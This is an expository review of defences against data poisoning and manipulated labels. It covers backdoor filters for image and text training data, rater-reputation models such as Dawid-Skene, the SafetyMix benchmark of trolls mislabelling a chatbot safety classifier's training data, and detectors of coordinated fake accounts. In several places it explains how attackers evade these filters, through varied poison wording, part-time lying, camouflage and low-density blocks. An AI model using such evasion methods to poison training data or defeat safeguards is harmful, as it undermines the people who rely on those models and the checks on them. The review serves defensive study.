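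A high catch rate did not always stop the attack. In one of the 19 tests, the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate went from 93% to 94%. In a separate control on the same attack, removing all the poison reduced the success rate to under 2%. In another series of tests, the filter missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. In one case, an attacker who knew the filter and varied the repeated wording cut the catch rate to 12.7%, although the attack then succeeded only about 16% of the time. In another, evasion cut the catch rate to 1% but also reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 8% before any filtering. Both cases support Li and colleagues' premise that hiding an attack weakens it, but the weakened attack is not always harmless.

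*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to dominate the prediction, so the probabilities change less for a poisoned image than for a clean one. The filter sets its cut-off using 100 images known to be clean. Lin and colleagues compared it with 12 existing filters on 10 attacks, using versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were much rarer than others.

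*SCR* (2026) reports the best figures. Its filter first looks for suspicious classes, then for poisoned images within them. It caught at least 98% of the poisoned images in every setting, and its average false positive rate was below 2% on each of three image datasets. Every competing filter failed on at least one attack per dataset.

| Test | Filter | Poison caught | Clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
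| Li and colleagues: captioned images, 19 attacks | TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| | VDC, the next best | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Lin and colleagues: images, largest class twice the smallest, 10 attacks | RPP | 91% | 11% |
| | Spectral signatures | 43% | 6% |
| Lin and colleagues: images, largest class 100 times the smallest, 10 attacks | RPP | 71% | 13% |
| | Spectral signatures | 24% | 8% |
| *SCR*: three image datasets | SCR | At least 98% | Under 2% |
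| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*: text, three tasks | Perplexity | 0 to 2.8% | At most 5%, by design |

(The rows for Lin and colleagues are averages of their separate results for the ten attacks.)

These rates are not directly comparable, and the contrast between the top and bottom of the table partly reflects who ran the tests, since researchers who propose a filter or an attack choose what to test it against. VDC caught 98% of the poison in one of Li and colleagues' tests and none in another. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot rely on a filter's average detection rate over attacks chosen by someone else.

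### Rare but correct examples

A filter that always discards 5% of the data discards honest data when nobody is attacking. From 10,000 honest messages, it removes the 500 most unusual, such as a customer's 3,000-word order or a note in Welsh. If many of the removed messages come from one small group of users, that group loses much of its influence on the filter.

Filters that set their own removal rate can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on data without any poison, and it removed 5 to 10% of collections from a single origin and 20% of a mixture. Each origin in a mixture has its own typical wording and imagery, which can look like a shared pattern. *GradSentry* (2026) found that two filters based on clustering wrongly flagged many examples in several clean datasets, probably because such methods sort examples into normal and abnormal groups even when none are abnormal.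 SCR, by contrast, found no suspicious class in any of its three clean datasets and removed nothing.

When some classes are rare, filters can both miss poisoned data and flag clean data. In Lin and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a filter called ASSET caught 97.5% of the poison when the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest, but it also flagged 53% of the clean images. At a ratio of 200 to one, it caught none of the poison. Many filters depend on statistics for each class or for the whole dataset, and a small class gives them too few examples. Lin and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned images does more damage when classes are unequal.

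RPP scores each image separately to avoid this problem. In theory, its false positive rate is at most about 6% at the settings used, provided that the 100 clean images are representative. The measured averages were roughly twice that.

A better anomaly score cannot fully remove this difficulty. In the example from Kearns and Li's proof, the genuine wine offer and the planted charity appeal are equally rare among the spam. A filter strict enough to discard one for its rarity will also discard the other.

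## Judging sources by their record

The accounts that reported the wine offer and the charity appeal may have different histories. If one account labelled 500 earlier messages well and the other was wrong about most of its 50, the operator has reason to believe the first. A *reputation* is a score that the operator computes from a source's past inputs and uses to weight its later ones. To compute it, the operator has to know how often each source was right, but nobody has established the right answer for most inputs.

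### Check items

The direct way to measure a source's accuracy is to mix check items into its ordinary work and count the correct answers. The count is less precise than it looks. By the usual formula, an account that gets 80 out of 100 check items right has a true accuracy between about 72% and 88%, with 95% confidence. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a slightly narrower range of 74% to 86%. With 16 right out of 20, the range runs from under 60% to over 90%. Twenty items are enough to expose most people who answer at random, but the range is too wide for ranking ordinary users.

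Check items are also expensive, because somebody has to establish the right answers and raters spend time on them, yet the operator learns nothing new about the mail from them. If the operator reuses the same items to save money, attackers can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and lie about the rest.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Agreement with other raters might seem a good substitute for known answers. But as Passonneau and Carpenter point out, two raters who give the wrong answer to every yes/no question agree with each other 100% of the time. The standard method therefore estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. It comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who worked on medical records in which doctors' accounts of the same patient differed. For a spam filter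 it has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each message, for example by majority vote.
2. Using these guesses, estimate each rater's *sensitivity* (the share of spam they call spam) and *specificity* (the share of legitimate mail they call legitimate).
3. Using these rates, recalculate the probability that each message is spam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose five raters label eight messages. Messages 1 to 4 are spam and 5 to 8 are legitimate, but the operator doesn't know which are which. Raters A and B are always right, C is always wrong, and D and E are right half the time.

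| Message | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | legit | legit | spam | spam |
| 2 | spam | spam | legit | spam | legit | spam |
| 3 | spam | spam | legit | legit | spam | spam |
| 4 | spam | spam | legit | spam | legit | spam |
| 5 | legit | legit | spam | legit | legit | legit |
| 6 | legit | legit | spam | spam | legit | legit |
| 7 | legit | legit | spam | legit | spam | legit |
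| 8 | legit | legit | spam | spam | spam | spam |

The majority is wrong about message 8, so the first guess is that five messages are spam and three are legitimate. Judged against that guess, A and B were each right about four of the five spam messages and all three legitimate ones. C was right about only one spam message and no legitimate ones. D and E were each right about three spam messages and two legitimate ones.

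Now the operator recalculates message 8, which A and B called legitimate and the others called spam. For each possible truth, the operator multiplies the share of such messages by the chance of each rater's answer:

- If it is spam: 5/8 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.0018
- If it is legitimate: 3/8 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.0417

The probability of spam is 0.0018/(0.0018 + 0.0417), or about 4%, so one round has reversed the majority's verdict. The reversal comes from the third rater, C, who labels one in five spam messages as spam but does the same to every legitimate message. A "spam" vote from C therefore multiplies the odds that the message is legitimate by five.

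The next estimate of the raters is already close to the truth. (The last column gives a score explained below.)

| Rater | First estimate: sensitivity, specificity | Second estimate: sensitivity, specificity | Spammer score, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 0.96 |
| C | 20%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 0.96 |
| D and E | 60%, 67% | 50%, 50% | 0.00 |

Eight messages are far too few in practice. With so little data, some rates come out as exactly 0 or 100%, and one surprising answer can then decide a message's label regardless of the other answers. Passonneau and Carpenter prevent this by adding a small fraction to each count. They used the method to label word meanings, with up to 25 paid online raters per sentence, and the labels cost less than half as much to collect as with the conventional approach using trained annotators. None of their datasets showed signs of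 hostile labelling, so their success is evidence only about how the method handles noise.

### When the liars outnumber the rest

The votes in the table are exactly as probable if all eight true labels are reversed, A and B are the liars, C is the only truthful rater, and D and E are still guessing. The method chose correctly only because it started from the majority vote, which was right about seven of the eight messages. With too many hostile raters, as Passonneau and Carpenter put it, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". A few check items, whose true labels the operator already knows, remove the ambiguity. If the operator knows for certain that message 8 is legitimate, A and B are the raters to believe.

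In practice the method can fail before liars reach a majority. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers and five experts and added up to 40 saboteurs. The better probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, although their results varied more from run to run. A majority vote that weighted each worker did worse than an unweighted one once saboteurs reached about 30%. In *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (2016), however, even largely inaccurate estimates of reputation improved results a great deal. The paper also warns that an advanced method for decoding all tasks jointly can do extremely badly against adversaries if the operator applies it naively.

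The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. Attackers can break both assumptions, and coordinated attackers deliberately break the second. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses the second assumption to test for them. If honest raters err independently, their individual error rates determine how often each pair agrees, which gives the table of pairwise agreements a simple mathematical structure. The paper's algorithm uses that structure to split the raters into two groups. To decide which group is honest, it needs either one rater the operator trusts or the assumption that most raters are honest. It then merges the suspects' answers into a single vote, so that 50 suspects count as one rater.

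With a trusted rater, this approach can in principle work even if most raters are hostile, as long as more than four are honest (for yes/no labels). It assumes that attackers don't see the honest raters' answers. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi) allows almost half of the workers to err in any way, including in perfect collusion, but requires the others to follow a simpler model in which each has one error rate for all tasks.

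### Random answers and consistent lies

A rater's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful the rater is. In a mailbox that is 90% legitimate, someone who labels everything "legitimate" without reading it is 90% accurate. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, propose a better measure. They use "spammer" for a person who labels without looking, whatever the subject, and for yes/no labels they define the spammer score as

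(sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

The part in brackets is how much more often the rater answers "spam" for spam than for legitimate mail. It is zero for anyone whose answers don't depend on the message. Someone who tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, and someone who always answers "legitimate" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. Both score zero, as do D and E in the table. A perfect rater scores 1. Confusingly, a low score is bad.

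A rater who is always wrong also scores 1, because the square removes the minus sign. Raykar and Yu intend this, because a consistent liar has to know the right answer to avoid it, and an operator who detects the lying can reverse the labels to get the truth. In the table, C is as informative as A. An attacker who lies about everything therefore helps an operator who uses the Dawid-Skene method, provided most of the starting guesses are right.

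Raykar and Yu built the score into an algorithm that needs no check items. It repeatedly removes the raters whose answers carry little information and re-estimates the labels from the rest. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer raters. Operators can also keep every rater and give the worst ones less weight. *Balancing Quality and Variation* tested several methods, including MACE, which estimates the probability that each rater gives the true answer. Researchers usually use MACE to weight answers, but they also use it to exclude raters who fall below a chosen cut-off.

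People who label at random can still be detected when they use each label as often as the whole population does. *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017) simulated such people, each labelling 50 images. More than half received a reliability of 0.2 or less, and none reached 0.6. Estimating each rater's skill also limits the damage from random ratings. When *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) added up to nine random ratings to every item in a set of search results, the mean, the median and the majority vote worsened significantly more than methods that model each rater's expertise.

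### Workers who follow no statistical model

Real people may not make errors at random with a fixed probability. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) lists strategies that earlier studies had reported or suspected. Some workers give everything the more common label. Others label the first few tasks accurately to pass an entrance test, then label the rest at random. Others give one answer to certain types of task and the opposite answer to the rest.

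A simple rule against one of these strategies, removing every account that only ever answers "legitimate", can also remove many honest users. If 98% of mail is legitimate, an honest and accurate user who labels 20 messages has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no spam, in which case the rule removes that user. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that the rule's error rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

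Their own method assumes only that hostile workers are a minority and that their pattern of answers differs from the honest one. For every message with conflicting labels, the workers who said "spam" share one penalty point, and the workers who said "legitimate" share another. If nine people say "spam" and one says "legitimate", the nine get 1/9 of a point each and the dissenter gets a full point. A worker's final penalty is the average over all the messages they labelled. In the table of eight messages, A and B get about 0.34, D and E 0.39, and C 0.54. So C, the liar whose labels the Dawid-Skene method treats as valuable evidence, is the first candidate for removal here. Removing C only turns the wrong majority on message 8 into a tie of two votes each, whereas the Dawid-Skene method gets the message right. However, removal doesn't depend on C continuing to lie, as the Dawid-Skene method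 does.

Sharing the penalty helps groups. If ten accounts plant the same false label, each gets only a tenth of a point, and Jagabathula and colleagues give an example in which this version classifies every attacker as honest. In their second version, one account on each side takes the whole point, and the algorithm chooses these accounts to spread the points as evenly as possible. Each member of a small group that attacks many messages then still ends up with many points.

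In tests on five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with the highest penalties improved accuracy by 9.8% on average across six ways of combining labels. The gain suggests that some real workers do not fit the usual models. However, if honest workers never make mistakes, *k* attackers who know the honest workers' answers can choose labels that make them indistinguishable from *k* of those workers. For some messages, the operator can then do no better than guess at random, because two different sets of true labels would produce the same data, as in Kearns and Li's proof.

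### SafetyMix

All of these methods compare several people's labels for the same item. A chatbot's users each have their own conversations, so often no one else has labelled the same item. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied this situation in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). In their benchmark, SafetyMix, a classifier learns to recognise unsafe messages by training on users' own messages and labels, some of which come from "trolls".

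Ju and colleagues assigned real messages from an earlier collection to invented users, with about ten messages each. Half of the users in every test were honest "helpers" and half were trolls of one type. Some trolls sent difficult messages, such as insults without any swear words. The training set had only 200 messages, from about 20 users, because the task would otherwise have been too easy.

Without other people's labels to compare against, the defences compare each user's labels with a model's predictions. They split the data into parts, train a model on all parts but one, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. Example removal discards every message whose label differs from the prediction. User removal discards all of a user's messages if too many of their labels differ. The combined method removes the worst users first, then everyone else's mismatched messages. The table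 gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test data, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

| Mixed 50/50 with helpers | Messages they send | Labels they give | No defence | Example removal | User removal | Combined | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (helpers only) | Ordinary | Correct | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls | Ordinary | 80% flipped | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
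| Master trolls | Difficult | 80% flipped | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe trolls | Both kinds | Always "safe" | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | Ordinary | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls | Difficult, all unsafe | Always "safe" | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

When trolls flipped 80% of their labels, the combined method came closest to perfect removal, which itself had an error of 8% because it left less data to train on. User removal alone did worse than example removal because, as Ju and colleagues explain, it also discards the correct labels that such trolls give. A softer version scored each message partly by its own label and partly by the average of the same user's other messages, and its error was 15%.

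The combined method found 83% of the troll examples in this test, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. By these figures, it must have discarded more than half of all the training data. A chatbot company with millions of messages can tolerate that loss more easily than a small project can.

Lazy trolls do about half as much damage as trolls who flip labels, but they also mislabel half as many messages (40% rather than 80%), because a random label is right half the time. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of malice. For yes/no labels, a lazy troll is statistically identical to a liar who flips 40% of labels at random.

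No defence helped against gaslight trolls, who send only difficult unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. Soft bootstrapping, which mixes each user's label with the model's prediction during training, matched the undefended classifier's 21%, and every other defence made the classifier worse. The results for example removal suggest one reason, since only 29% of the messages it discarded came from trolls and the rest were honest. Unsafe messages made up a tenth of the original collection, and a model trained on many insults labelled "safe" may predict "safe" for messages that honest users labelled "unsafe".

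Ju and colleagues suspect that the lack of correctly labelled difficult messages is part of the problem. It can't be the whole problem, because perfect removal also leaves no such messages and still lowers the error to 5%. The strangest result came from user removal, where the error rose to 38% even though the method removed 63% of the troll examples and nothing else.

A second test used conversations that members of the public had with BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Three paid workers labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers inserted a conversation with a known answer to catch careless workers. An existing safety classifier identified bad messages more reliably when it scored each message together with the same user's other messages than when it scored each one alone. However, this test measured who was rude or unhelpful to the chatbot, not who gave it false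 labels.

SafetyMix is now mainly of historical interest. Its classifier had 128 million parameters and used data from 20 users, so its error rates should not be applied to current chatbots. Its trolls also do not coordinate, since those who flip labels do so at random.

### The part-time liar

A liar who knows that the operator keeps a record can tell the truth most of the time. Suppose the liar can judge mail with 90% accuracy but reverses one label in five. The final label is correct if the liar keeps a right judgment or reverses a wrong one, so the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. An honest but careless user who is right 74% of the time has the same overall record.

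If the liar reverses labels at random, no statistic will separate the liar from the careless user, and the operator loses nothing by treating both as 74% accurate. If the reversed fifth instead consists of all the watch adverts, the liar is still 74% accurate overall, but 10% accurate on watch adverts and 90% accurate on everything else, while the careless user is 74% accurate on both.

The operator needs enough labels from each account to tell a liar who mislabels watch adverts from a careless user. With 100 labels, 20 of them on watch adverts, the liar gets about two of the 20 right and the careless user about 15, a difference that will hardly ever arise by chance. With 20 labels, only four are on watch adverts. A rule that flags anybody who is wrong on all four catches about 66% of such liars, but also 0.46% of careless users. The operator also has to know which topic to examine, because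 checking every sender, product and subject separately makes it much more likely that some record will look suspicious by chance.

The ordinary Dawid-Skene model does not distinguish between topics, so it gives the liar a single set of error rates, which can be worse than using no reputations at all. The model weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. If every rater is equally accurate on spam and legitimate mail, the liar's vote has a weight of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The 1,000 honest raters recognise a watch advert 60% of the time, and if they are 60% accurate on all mail, each of their votes has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Each liar's vote therefore counts for about two and a half honest votes. The advertiser would need 250 lying accounts to tie an unweighted vote, but only about 97 to tie the weighted one.

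Gambardella, State and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference*, show that even partial disguise can make an attacker hard to identify. They wrote a toy film recommender in which some users secretly promote one film, ran the simulation 100,000 times, and gave most weight to the runs whose ratings resembled the observed ones. When the attacker made no effort to hide, the method identified the right user almost with certainty. When the attacker partly disguised the ratings, the method assigned a probability of 0.85 to nobody being malicious and 0.15 to the true explanation. Neither probability is a mistake, because honest users could have produced the same ratings in many ways.

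### Earning trust and starting again

Attackers can also concentrate their lies in certain periods. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews the known attacks on reputation, including strategic oscillation, in which an account earns trust, uses it to carry out an attack, and then earns it again.

A common formula gives an account with *r* right and *s* wrong inputs a score of (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). After 98 accurate reports, the score is 99/100, or 0.99. Ten false reports in a row lower it only to 99/110, or 0.90, so the account still has a high score at the end of the attack.

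The usual fix is a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old reports. If every new report multiplies the earlier counts by 0.9, the same account's score starts at 0.92 and falls to 0.37 after ten lies, but ten accurate reports then bring it back to 0.73. Forgetting also hurts honest users, because years of good work count for little after a bad week. TrustGuard, one of the systems Prost describes, accounts for oscillation directly.

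Building trust takes an attacker effort, and the operator receives 98 accurate reports in the meantime. The attack is worthwhile when the attacker gains enough from the later lies to justify that effort, which is likely if the attacker can earn trust on easy items. Attackers who hijack accounts skip this effort because they take over the reputation the owners have built.

An attacker whose account has a bad reputation can also return under another name. In the formula above, a new account starts at 1/2, so an attacker whose score has dropped to 0.37 gains by registering again. Sporas, an early reputation system, removes this incentive by starting newcomers at the lowest possible score, but this means that honest newcomers' reports hardly count at first. Prost cites an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that distrust of newcomers is unavoidable where people can easily get new names.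 The exception is a system that limits each person to one name that cannot be replaced, which they show how to build with cryptography.

Prost argues that limits on how much an account may do, and rules that make reputation slower to gain than to lose, work only if new identities cost something. Otherwise an attacker who reaches a limit opens another account. His own proposal ranks each account by the weakest of several measures, so that raising one of them by trickery doesn't help. In simulations, networks of fake identities lost rank once they cheated more than a little, but the ranking of honest accounts also followed their quality less closely. He has not built the system. (Other schemes come with a proven limit on the total damage an account can do.)

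### Catching occasional misbehaviour online

Most of these methods examine a finished set of labels, but a recommender has to evaluate its users while it serves them, using one response at a time. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for detecting users who behave normally most of the time and occasionally give false responses.

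The method relies on groups of users with similar tastes. It starts by linking every user to every other user. As responses arrive, it cuts the link between two users if their estimated tastes differ by more than chance and some corruption could explain. Users who remain linked form a cluster. The method then estimates each user's taste twice. The first estimate uses only that user's responses, weighted equally. The second uses the whole cluster's responses but gives less weight to those about items on which the user's taste is still uncertain, because false responses could do the most harm there. If the two estimates are too far apart, the method flags the user.

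Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 100 of them corrupt, for a million rounds. They measured AUC, the chance that a random corrupt user looks more suspicious than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC rose from 0.60 after 200,000 rounds to 0.855 at the end. When the users' tastes came from real ratings but the false responses were still simulated, the AUC reached 0.85 for the film site MovieLens, 0.84 for Amazon and only 0.63 for the review site Yelp.

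An AUC of 0.84 is less useful when few users are corrupt. The Amazon test had 1,400 users, about 49 of them corrupt. On average, 16% of the honest users, or about 216 people, looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen corrupt user. An operator who started with the most suspicious user and worked down the list would accuse many honest people before reaching most of the corrupt ones.

Corrupt users gave false responses only in the first 20,000 rounds. In the simulated test, that was about 20 responses each, followed by about 980 honest ones. The results therefore don't show how well the method would catch users who earn trust with honest responses and then start lying.

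Wang and colleagues prove that, once the method has had time to form the right clusters, anyone it flags is very probably corrupt. They don't prove a limit on how many corrupt users it misses. They also assume that everyone in a cluster has exactly the same taste and that the total amount of corruption is limited. Attackers who gave the same false responses throughout would probably form their own cluster, and each of them would match it well.

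## Finding accounts that act together

Close agreement can make coordinated attackers look like users with a shared taste, but it can also expose them if independent people would rarely agree in that way. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, give the example of Twitter accounts that change their names. It is not unusual for one account to do this, but several accounts that keep passing the same names among themselves are unlikely to be doing so by chance. An operator can see this pattern only by comparing accounts with one another.

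### From shared behaviour to clusters

Slightly condensed, the method that Pacheco and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Choose a *trace*, meaning a kind of behaviour that independent accounts would rarely have in common, such as posting the same links or being active at the same times. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
2. Draw a network with accounts on one side and traces on the other, and connect each account to its own traces.
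3. Calculate how similar the traces of each pair of accounts are.
4. Keep only the strongest links between accounts, such as the top 1%.
5. Extract the groups of accounts that are still connected, and inspect them by hand.

In the second step, the operator can give rare traces more weight, because common ones, such as mentions of the same celebrity, are weak evidence of coordination. A common formula for the weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that show the trace. Among a million accounts, a link that 100,000 posted gets a weight of ln(10), or 2.3, while a link that only 20 posted gets ln(50,000), or 10.8. For the third step, a simple measure of similarity is the number of traces two accounts share divided by the number that either of them has. Two accounts that each posted 50 links, ten of them the same, have a similarity of 10/90, or 0.11.

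Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data:

| Trace | Minimum activity | Pairs kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | 10 records | Any shared name | A network of 7,879 accounts, including a group of 722 that shared 181 names |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
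| Order of hashtags in a day | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags | Identical sequences | 1,809 accounts over three months |
| Retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria | 10 retweets | Top 0.5% | Clusters for and against the group |
| Half-hour periods of activity, in tweets about cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | Top 0.5% | Clusters promoting particular coins, plus spam and advertising |

*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists methods that link accounts that reply to the same tweet, post similar text, or share the same web address within a short time.

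The method finds coordination, which need not be hostile. On one day in October 2018, the largest hashtag group was 404 accounts tweeting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence, and the accounts' tweets called for stricter gun laws. Whether organised but sincere users count as attackers is a separate question. Pacheco and colleagues also warn that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from unconnected people. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) adds memes and viral trends as innocent causes of aligned behaviour.

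Checking whether accounts are automated isn't enough to tell whether they are coordinated, either. Pacheco and colleagues had bot-detector scores for three of their five datasets, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

The last step can also merge separate groups, since a single link is enough to join two clusters. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) deals with this problem in app reviews, where several paid workers may promote the same app, each with their own set of accounts. Its algorithm divides the network where the links are weakest and keeps dividing as long as both parts are more tightly connected than the whole. Each remaining group may belong to a different worker.

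### How much overlap chance can explain

Pacheco and colleagues set their cut-offs by judgement and manual checks, and left a formal test against chance to later work. To see the basic calculation, suppose two accounts each rate 50 of a shop's 10,000 items and have ten in common. If both chose at random, each of the first account's 50 items would have a 50/10,000 chance of being among the second account's, so they would share 50 × 50/10,000 = 0.25 items on average.

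The probability that they share exactly *k* items is

C(50, *k*) × C(9,950, 50 − *k*) / C(10,000, 50),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. Adding up the results for ten or more gives about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 30 trillion.

However, an operator who searches a million accounts compares about 500 billion pairs, so even unlikely matches will occur by chance. The operator can estimate how many innocent pairs would reach the cut-off by multiplying the number of pairs by the probability that any one innocent pair reaches it.

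| Shared items | Probability for one pair | Innocent pairs expected among a million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million |
| 8 or more | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50 |
| 10 or more | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.017 |

Five shared items are 20 times the expected number, but a cut-off of five would still flag more than two million innocent pairs. With a cut-off of ten, the chance of flagging even one innocent pair is below 2%, so random choice is a very poor explanation for two accounts having ten items in common.

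Shared taste can also explain the overlap innocently. Suppose both accounts belong to fans of the same kind of music, who choose their 50 items from the same 500. They would share five items on average, and the probability of sharing ten or more is about 1.8%. A thousand such fans form 499,500 pairs, of which about 9,200 would share at least ten items. Each fan would be linked to about 18 others, enough for the fifth step to group nearly all the fans into one large, innocent cluster.

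The first calculation therefore rules out chance but not shared taste. Pacheco and colleagues suggest a more realistic comparison: shuffle the links between accounts and traces many times and count how often such a strong similarity appears. A shuffle can account for each item's popularity, but it removes the similarity that comes from shared taste as well as any that comes from a plan, so the fans would still stand out. The operator would do better to compare the two accounts with other fans, or to add a trace that taste doesn't explain. Two fans may well rate the same ten albums, but they are very unlikely to do so in the same order within the same few minutes.

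### Fake rating profiles

Attackers who want to promote a film on a recommender can create many accounts that all give it the top rating. They also have each account rate other films so that it looks normal. Researchers call this a shilling or profile injection attack. The attack relies on the accounts sharing a target. In simulations by Gambardella and colleagues, malicious users changed the ratings most when they promoted the same film, and less as their targets became more varied.

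Mehta and Nejdl (2009) look for accounts that act together using principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table of numbers. They first put every user's ratings on a common scale, then calculate how closely each pair of users' ratings rise and fall together. The main patterns in these figures usually reflect tastes, such as a preference for thrillers over romances, and each user has a weight in each pattern. The method flags the users with the smallest weights.

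The method works because an attacker often fills a profile with random ratings close to each film's average, and these don't reflect any taste. The fake users agree about the promoted film, but one film contributes little to the overall variation. This is the opposite of the spectral signatures method, where the poisoned images lie furthest out along the main direction. Mehta and Nejdl reported that their method was more accurate than earlier detectors and didn't need known attacks to learn from.

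An attacker can avoid detection by copying real users' ratings, which gives the fake profiles normal weights. If there are very many fake profiles, their shared pattern can become one of the main patterns. The operator also has to decide how many accounts to flag. Honest users with rare tastes may have small weights too.

*A Large Language Model-Based Detection Method for Poisoning Attacks in Recommender Systems* argues that detectors that rely on ratings alone are ineffective against well-camouflaged attacks. It therefore adds the labels of the rated items, which it represents with a language model, and reports better detection than competing methods on MovieLens film ratings and Amazon data.

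Researchers usually have to invent the attacks they use to test such detectors. *Defending online reputation systems against collaborative unfair raters through signal modeling* (2009) instead used a public "Rating Challenge" to collect unfair ratings from real people. Its defence significantly reduced the effect of these ratings compared with existing schemes. It also notes that detection is hard for any method when an item has few honest ratings and unfair ones make up much of the total.

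### Dense blocks and camouflage

Sellers of fake reviews and followers use the same accounts for many customers. If a seller controls 200 accounts and works for 200 shops, the reviews form a *dense block*, a set of accounts and a set of shops with far more links between them than usual. The seller can camouflage the accounts by having them also review popular shops that haven't paid.

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that finds such blocks despite the camouflage. In its simplest form, the algorithm scores a group by dividing the number of links inside it by its total number of accounts and products. In one test, Hooi and colleagues took 2,000 users and 2,000 products from Amazon, with about 2,400 reviews between them, so the whole network scored 2,400/4,000, or 0.6. They then planted 200 fake accounts and 200 products. When the fake accounts reviewed 4% of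 the possible account-product pairs, the block contained 1,600 reviews and scored 1,600/400, or 4.

The algorithm starts with the whole network and removes the member whose removal leaves the highest score, usually the one with the fewest links. It repeats this until no members are left, then returns the highest-scoring group it found. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group's score is at least half of the best possible score.

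Camouflage doesn't help attackers because their reviews of honest products lie outside the block and don't change its score. To avoid flagging products that are merely popular, FRAUDAR gives each review a weight of 1/ln(*d* + 5), where *d* is the number of reviews the product has. A review of a product with ten reviews has a weight of 0.37, and a review of one with 10,000 has a weight of 0.11. The weight must depend on the product and not on the account, or attackers could lower the weight of all their reviews by writing more of them.

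In the Amazon tests, Hooi and colleagues measured success with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are fake with the share of fake accounts that are flagged. The best possible score is 1. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 for all blocks with a density of at least 4%, whether the attackers used no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, or hijacked accounts. An earlier method, SpokEn, reached 0.9 only without camouflage and at densities above 6%.

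The researchers also ran FRAUDAR on a copy of Twitter from July 2009 with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It found a block of 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68% of all possible links present, which gives an unweighted score of about 1,400. The researchers then judged samples from the block and two control groups without knowing which group each account came from. In the block, they classed 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled accounts being followed as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts outside the block with similar numbers of followers and 12% of random accounts.

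The block was clearly suspicious, but suspending all of it would have penalized many accounts that showed no such sign of fraud. Some may have belonged to people who simply follow everyone who follows them.

FRAUDAR can miss a fake block that is much less dense than the densest honest ones, so the amount of fraud that can escape detection depends on the site. Hooi and colleagues calculate that 50 fake accounts serving 100 to 1,000 customers on TripAdvisor must keep the density below 2% to avoid detection, which is less than one fake review per customer on average. The calculation assumes that at least half of each customer's reviews are fake. More fraud could escape detection in their Amazon data.

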